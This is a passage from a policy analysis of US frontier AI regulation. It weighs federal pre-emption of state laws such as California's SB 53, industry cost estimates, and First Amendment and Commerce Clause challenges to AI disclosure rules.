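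Trahan's outline would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal act and displace weaker ones, but it is not always clear which law is more protective. The 15-day deadline for incident reports in California's SB 53 is weaker than the 72 hours in the July federal text, but the federal text has no equivalent to SB 53's whistleblower protection. If judges compared the laws as a whole, they might strike down SB 53, including its whistleblower rules. Comparing them clause by clause would preserve the stricter parts.

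Some clauses would still be hard to rank. A state might require a report within 24 hours but only when someone has been hurt, while the federal law might allow 72 hours but cover near misses. Neither rule is plainly stronger, and a developer could easily obey both. The simplest solution would be to rely on the existing doctrine of conflict pre-emption, under which courts displace a state rule only when a company cannot comply with both it and the federal rule, or when the state rule obstructs the federal law. Butler favors this approach, combined with a federal law that matches the strongest state protections.

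The elections of 3 November made a federal floor more likely than a federal ceiling, at least in the House. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected to their fourth-ranking post, would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. He is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would set a federal floor. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also won a House seat and supports federal transparency rules and independently verified safety standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

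Even with their new majorities, Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to pass most bills, because overcoming a filibuster takes 60 votes. A federal floor would be far from the standard Trump asked for in March. If he vetoed one, overriding him with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January has to start again. At a debate on 1 December, Butler did not expect an AI bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one in that time.

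State laws may change sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more states and won attorney general offices in five, including Texas and Ohio. More states could therefore copy SB 53 or add to it, and more attorneys general may be willing to enforce such laws.

### What different state rules cost

Technology companies argue that a patchwork of state laws wastes money and slows the spread of AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents many of them, estimated in November 2025 that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

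The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. The association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. Only a few of those concern frontier developers, and nobody appears to have published an independent estimate of what the frontier laws cost. The association's estimate is therefore poor evidence for section 9, which would displace only the frontier rules and leave most of the others in place.

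Matt Schruers, the association's chief executive, has a better argument about definitions and conflicting duties. His example comes from online safety, where a company may have to verify users' ages while other rules limit the personal data it can collect to do so. He also warns that small businesses might leave states where compliance is too hard. The frontier laws have not yet produced a conflict like that. A developer can meet both California's and New York's deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, and the main duties don't apply to small businesses.

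Costs could still rise if more states write their own versions. Suppose each state's law cost a developer $2 million a year in legal work and staff time. Fifty such laws would cost $100 million a year, which is 0.25 percent of revenue for a company that earns $40 billion but 20 percent for one that earns $500 million. The total would be far lower if all 50 states accepted the same documents, as California and New York largely do. Audits are harder to share because each state could require its own auditor and standard.

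Obernolte and Trahan also argued for uniformity on grounds other than cost. They wrote that the most advanced systems are "built in one state and used in all 50", and that protection should not depend on a person's zip code. This is a good reason for a federal law, since an epidemic would cross state borders. But a federal floor, which state rules could exceed, would also protect people in every state. The argument supports a ceiling, which state rules could not exceed, only if stricter state rules would do more harm than good.

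Supporters of state laws reply that states can test ideas for Congress to build on. States can test procedures this way, but comparing them won't show whether a law prevents catastrophes, because developers sell the same models everywhere. Illinois will find out whether auditors catch developers breaking their commitments, and New York will find out whether reports filed within 72 hours contain useful information. A permanent federal ban on stricter state laws would end these experiments, possibly before Illinois' first audit.

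The most convincing argument for leaving states free to regulate is that Congress has not passed a law. The patchwork of state laws imposes an immediate but apparently modest burden, while the benefits of replacing it depend on a federal law that does not yet exist. Bullock also judged the June draft harmful overall because of its sweeping pre-emption. Barring states from going further than federal law would be easier to defend once a strong federal law was working.

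### Compelled speech

Companies can also challenge disclosure laws in court. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it, and it protects companies as well as people. The outcome often depends on how strictly a court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny requires a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest. Rational-basis review is the most lenient.

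No company appears to have sued over SB 53. The closest pending case is a challenge to AB 2013, California's law on training data, which xAI (now called SpaceXAI) filed at the end of 2025. The company argues that the law compels speech, is unconstitutionally vague and takes trade secrets without compensation. National Law Review's *THE UNMAKING OF GROK* (2026) quotes the complaint's description of AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". SB 53 is less exposed to the trade-secrets claim because it lets developers redact trade secrets.

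A district court applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to suspend AB 2013, California's AI disclosure law. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California wants rational-basis review. A broad ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois, although a group that supports California called xAI's chance of winning "probably pretty low". Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed skeptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November.

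The same court had ruled on climate disclosure nine days earlier in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a 2–1 decision summarized in National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). The court let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because these are facts about the business. It found two other requirements probably unconstitutional. One was to report emissions by suppliers and customers, which the court considered too remote from a company's own activities. The other was to report climate-related financial risks, which requires predictive and subjective judgments. The ruling is preliminary, and further review is possible.

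Some of the disclosures SB 53 requires resemble those that survived in court. A model's release date, supported languages and test scores are facts about the developer's own product. The summaries of catastrophic risk are more vulnerable to challenge because they involve predictions, and the predicted harm often depends on what a criminal does with the model. A developer could argue that this harm, like a customer's emissions, is caused by someone else.

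California would have good arguments in defense of SB 53. The law requires a developer to summarize assessments it has already carried out under its own safety framework, but not to agree with the state about the size of the risk. The state's interest in preventing mass deaths is also stronger than its interest in informing investors, which might help the law even under strict scrutiny. These arguments seem more likely than not to succeed, but *Sanchez* makes the outcome less certain. A Ninth Circuit ruling against the law would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which are in other circuits.

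This objection would also apply to federal rules, because the First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states. If a court held that California may not require risk summaries, the FRONTIER Act's transparency reports would face much the same challenge.

### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than a law's local benefits justify, a rule known as the dormant Commerce Clause. xAI relied on this rule in April 2026 when it sued over Colorado's 2024 AI act. According to Cahill's *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026), xAI, which has no offices in Colorado, complained that the act reached development work done entirely outside the state. Colorado replaced the act before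 any court ruled on this claim.

A developer could make a similar complaint about a frontier law, especially about rules on models it uses only internally in another state. New York's act is less open to this complaint because it has a territorial limit. SB 53 has no such limit, but Cooley notes that California courts generally presume a state law does not apply outside the state.

Supreme Court precedent favors the states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, although nearly all the pork sold there comes from outside the state. The Court declined to strike down state laws merely because they change how companies operate in other states. SB 53 also treats Californian developers no better than others. A similar challenge to state AI laws would be stronger if two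 states imposed duties that no developer could meet together, but none have so far.

Congress could settle this question in the states' favor, because it can authorize state rules that would otherwise burden interstate commerce too much. A federal law that set minimum requirements and expressly permitted stricter state laws would probably do so.
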